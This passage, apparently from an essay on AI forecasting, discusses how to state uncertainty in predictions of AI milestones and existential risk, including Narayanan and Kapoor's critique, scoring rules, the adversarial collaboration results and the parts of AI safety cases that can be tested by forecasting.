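Agreement between groups can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. The three medians for the time horizon run from 3 to 3.5 hours, but that range doesn't show how unsure each forecaster was. If a report had given "3 to 3.5 hours" as its range, METR's May result would already have passed the lower limit.

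Narrow ranges from different people can also contradict one another. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounted two predictions made on a podcast about when AI would match top human forecasters. The forecaster Nate Silver said 10–15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen said 1–2 years, so at least one of them had to be wrong. By July 2026 the institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported results on its own forecasting test. But in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems. Neither Silver's range nor Cowen's allowed for doubt about what "match" means. Silver's looks far too late by the institute's test, but the Metaculus results leave the question open.

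A published range should state the probability that it contains the answer, because even a wide range can mislead readers who don't know that probability. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition included outperforming top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that agreement happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who reads only "2039 to 2065" might not plan for anything before 2039, although the forecasts imply roughly a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25) by then.

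The institute did ask for such a range on another 2026 question. The median expert gave a 25% chance that leading AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee, and a 25% chance that they would be worth $21 million or more. Across many such questions, about half of the outcomes should fall inside the experts' ranges. One outcome won't show much, but a few dozen on unrelated questions would show whether the ranges are too narrow.

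### The case against probabilities of AI catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, but they object to estimates of existential risk, such as the chance that AI causes human extinction. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes them an explanation of where that probability came from, and that no forecaster can supply one.

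An insurer can explain its estimate of a driver's accident risk by pointing to thousands of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but neither shows whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system.

A tested theory can sometimes replace a reference class. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how technology will progress and how people will govern it.

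That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a track record can't reveal skill at forecasting rare events, though a good one could otherwise justify trusting someone's judgement without an explanation. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always reports the true probability, while the other never reports less than 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster will score better under the Brier score,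 and about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

However, checking only the events that the second forecaster rates at exactly 1% would reveal this fault faster than comparing overall scores. Only about 0.5% of those events would happen, and a sample of about 3,000 would usually be enough to show the difference. Getting that many would take roughly 300,000 forecasts in total, fewer than the Good Judgment Project collected. The bigger problem is the missing reference class, since the test would need thousands of events that resemble an AI catastrophe.

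The 2022 tournament also gives their conclusion some direct support. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. A government therefore couldn't use the best forecasters' views to decide whether to worry more or less about those risks. With only 38 resolved questions, though, the Institute could have missed a weak correlation.

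Researchers have tried to avoid the long wait for outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. It worked as well as ordinary scoring in some studies, including one on Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that using it to forecast AI catastrophe would encourage people to stay close to published medians.

They also think published estimates are probably too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study or forecast it. Scoring may also push estimates up, since the logarithmic score infinitely penalizes a forecast of 0% for an event that happens. Even an honest forecaster's average depends mostly on her higher figure. If she finds 0.01% and 10% equally believable, she should report about 5%, which hides how seriously she takes the lower figure.

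### Do decisions need a probability anyway?

One reply to people who refuse to state a probability is that their decision still depends on one. Friedman and colleagues argue that nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is probable enough to justify the downsides. If releasing a model is worthwhile only when the risk is below 3%, a board that releases it has acted as if the risk were below 3%, regardless of what it wrote in its minutes. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) make a similar point about policies such as trade deals. They also report the argument that every event is unique in some way, depending on which reference class is chosen.

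Vague language can hide the probability from the people who most need it. For example, America's military chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a "fair chance" of success, a phrase that stood for a private estimate of about 30%. Similarly, the Canadian analysts' numbers appeared in internal drafts but not in the finished reports.

The reply is right that decisions reflect beliefs about risk, but a decision to release shows only whether the board put the risk above or below 3%. The board therefore needs to defend a limit, not an exact figure. The reply is compatible with using ranges, unlike Elga's argument that rational people must have single probabilities. It also doesn't meet the demand for a public explanation, because an official can have a belief without being able to justify it to others.

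Ignorance of the risk also gives no reason to favor or oppose restrictions on AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose government restrictions, which they say would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. They replied that the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions, whereas in a safety case it is on the developer. So two people who agree completely about the evidence can reach opposite decisions because they place the burden of proof differently, and a better format for stating probabilities won't settle which of them is right.

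### Whether a wide range meets the objection

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find the source of their disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. An honest summary of both views would need a range at least that wide, with a top figure about 167 times the bottom one.

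As with a release decision, this range is enough to decide only if the break-even point lies outside it. Both groups should support a precaution that is worthwhile at any risk above 0.05%, so a government can adopt it without deciding who is right. If the break-even point is 3%, the range doesn't help, because the groups disagree about whether the risk is that high.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments choose policies that suit many possible levels of risk. They add that the policies should help even if the risk is negligible, which amounts to setting the bottom of the range near zero. The reader who objected to their essay also wanted the policies to help if the risk is high, a matching test for the top of the range. A government that applied both tests would be using a wide range, even if it didn't state one.

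However, the ends of the range are two groups' opinions, so the range doesn't supply the missing justification. The evidence doesn't rule out a risk below 0.12% or above 20%. Anyone who publishes such a range should label it as a spread of opinion, so that readers don't mistake it for a limit that tests or theory support.

### Safety claims that forecasters can and can't be scored on

The evidence for precision comes from questions that resolve soon and often. Tournament forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the question closed, and the Canadian forecasts covered about a year at most. The time horizon of a forecast about 2100 is more than 300 times as long as the tournament average, and no one could score a forecast of human extinction if it came true.

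Many smaller claims in a safety case resolve quickly. Evaluators could give probabilities that monitoring will detect a staged attack within a day, that an outside team will break the safeguards within three months, or that the next model will pass a certain test. A developer that made a few hundred such forecasts a year could learn whether its 90% claims come true nine times out of ten, and adjust its probabilities if they don't.

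It would learn much less about its 1% claims. If it made 300 of them and they were accurate, it should expect about three of the events to happen, but any number from zero to six would be unsurprising. For a claim of one in ten million, no realistic number of forecasts would be enough to test it. Participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds about catastrophe. Those answers could narrow the disagreement, but would test the forecasters' views about the path to a catastrophe rather than its probability.
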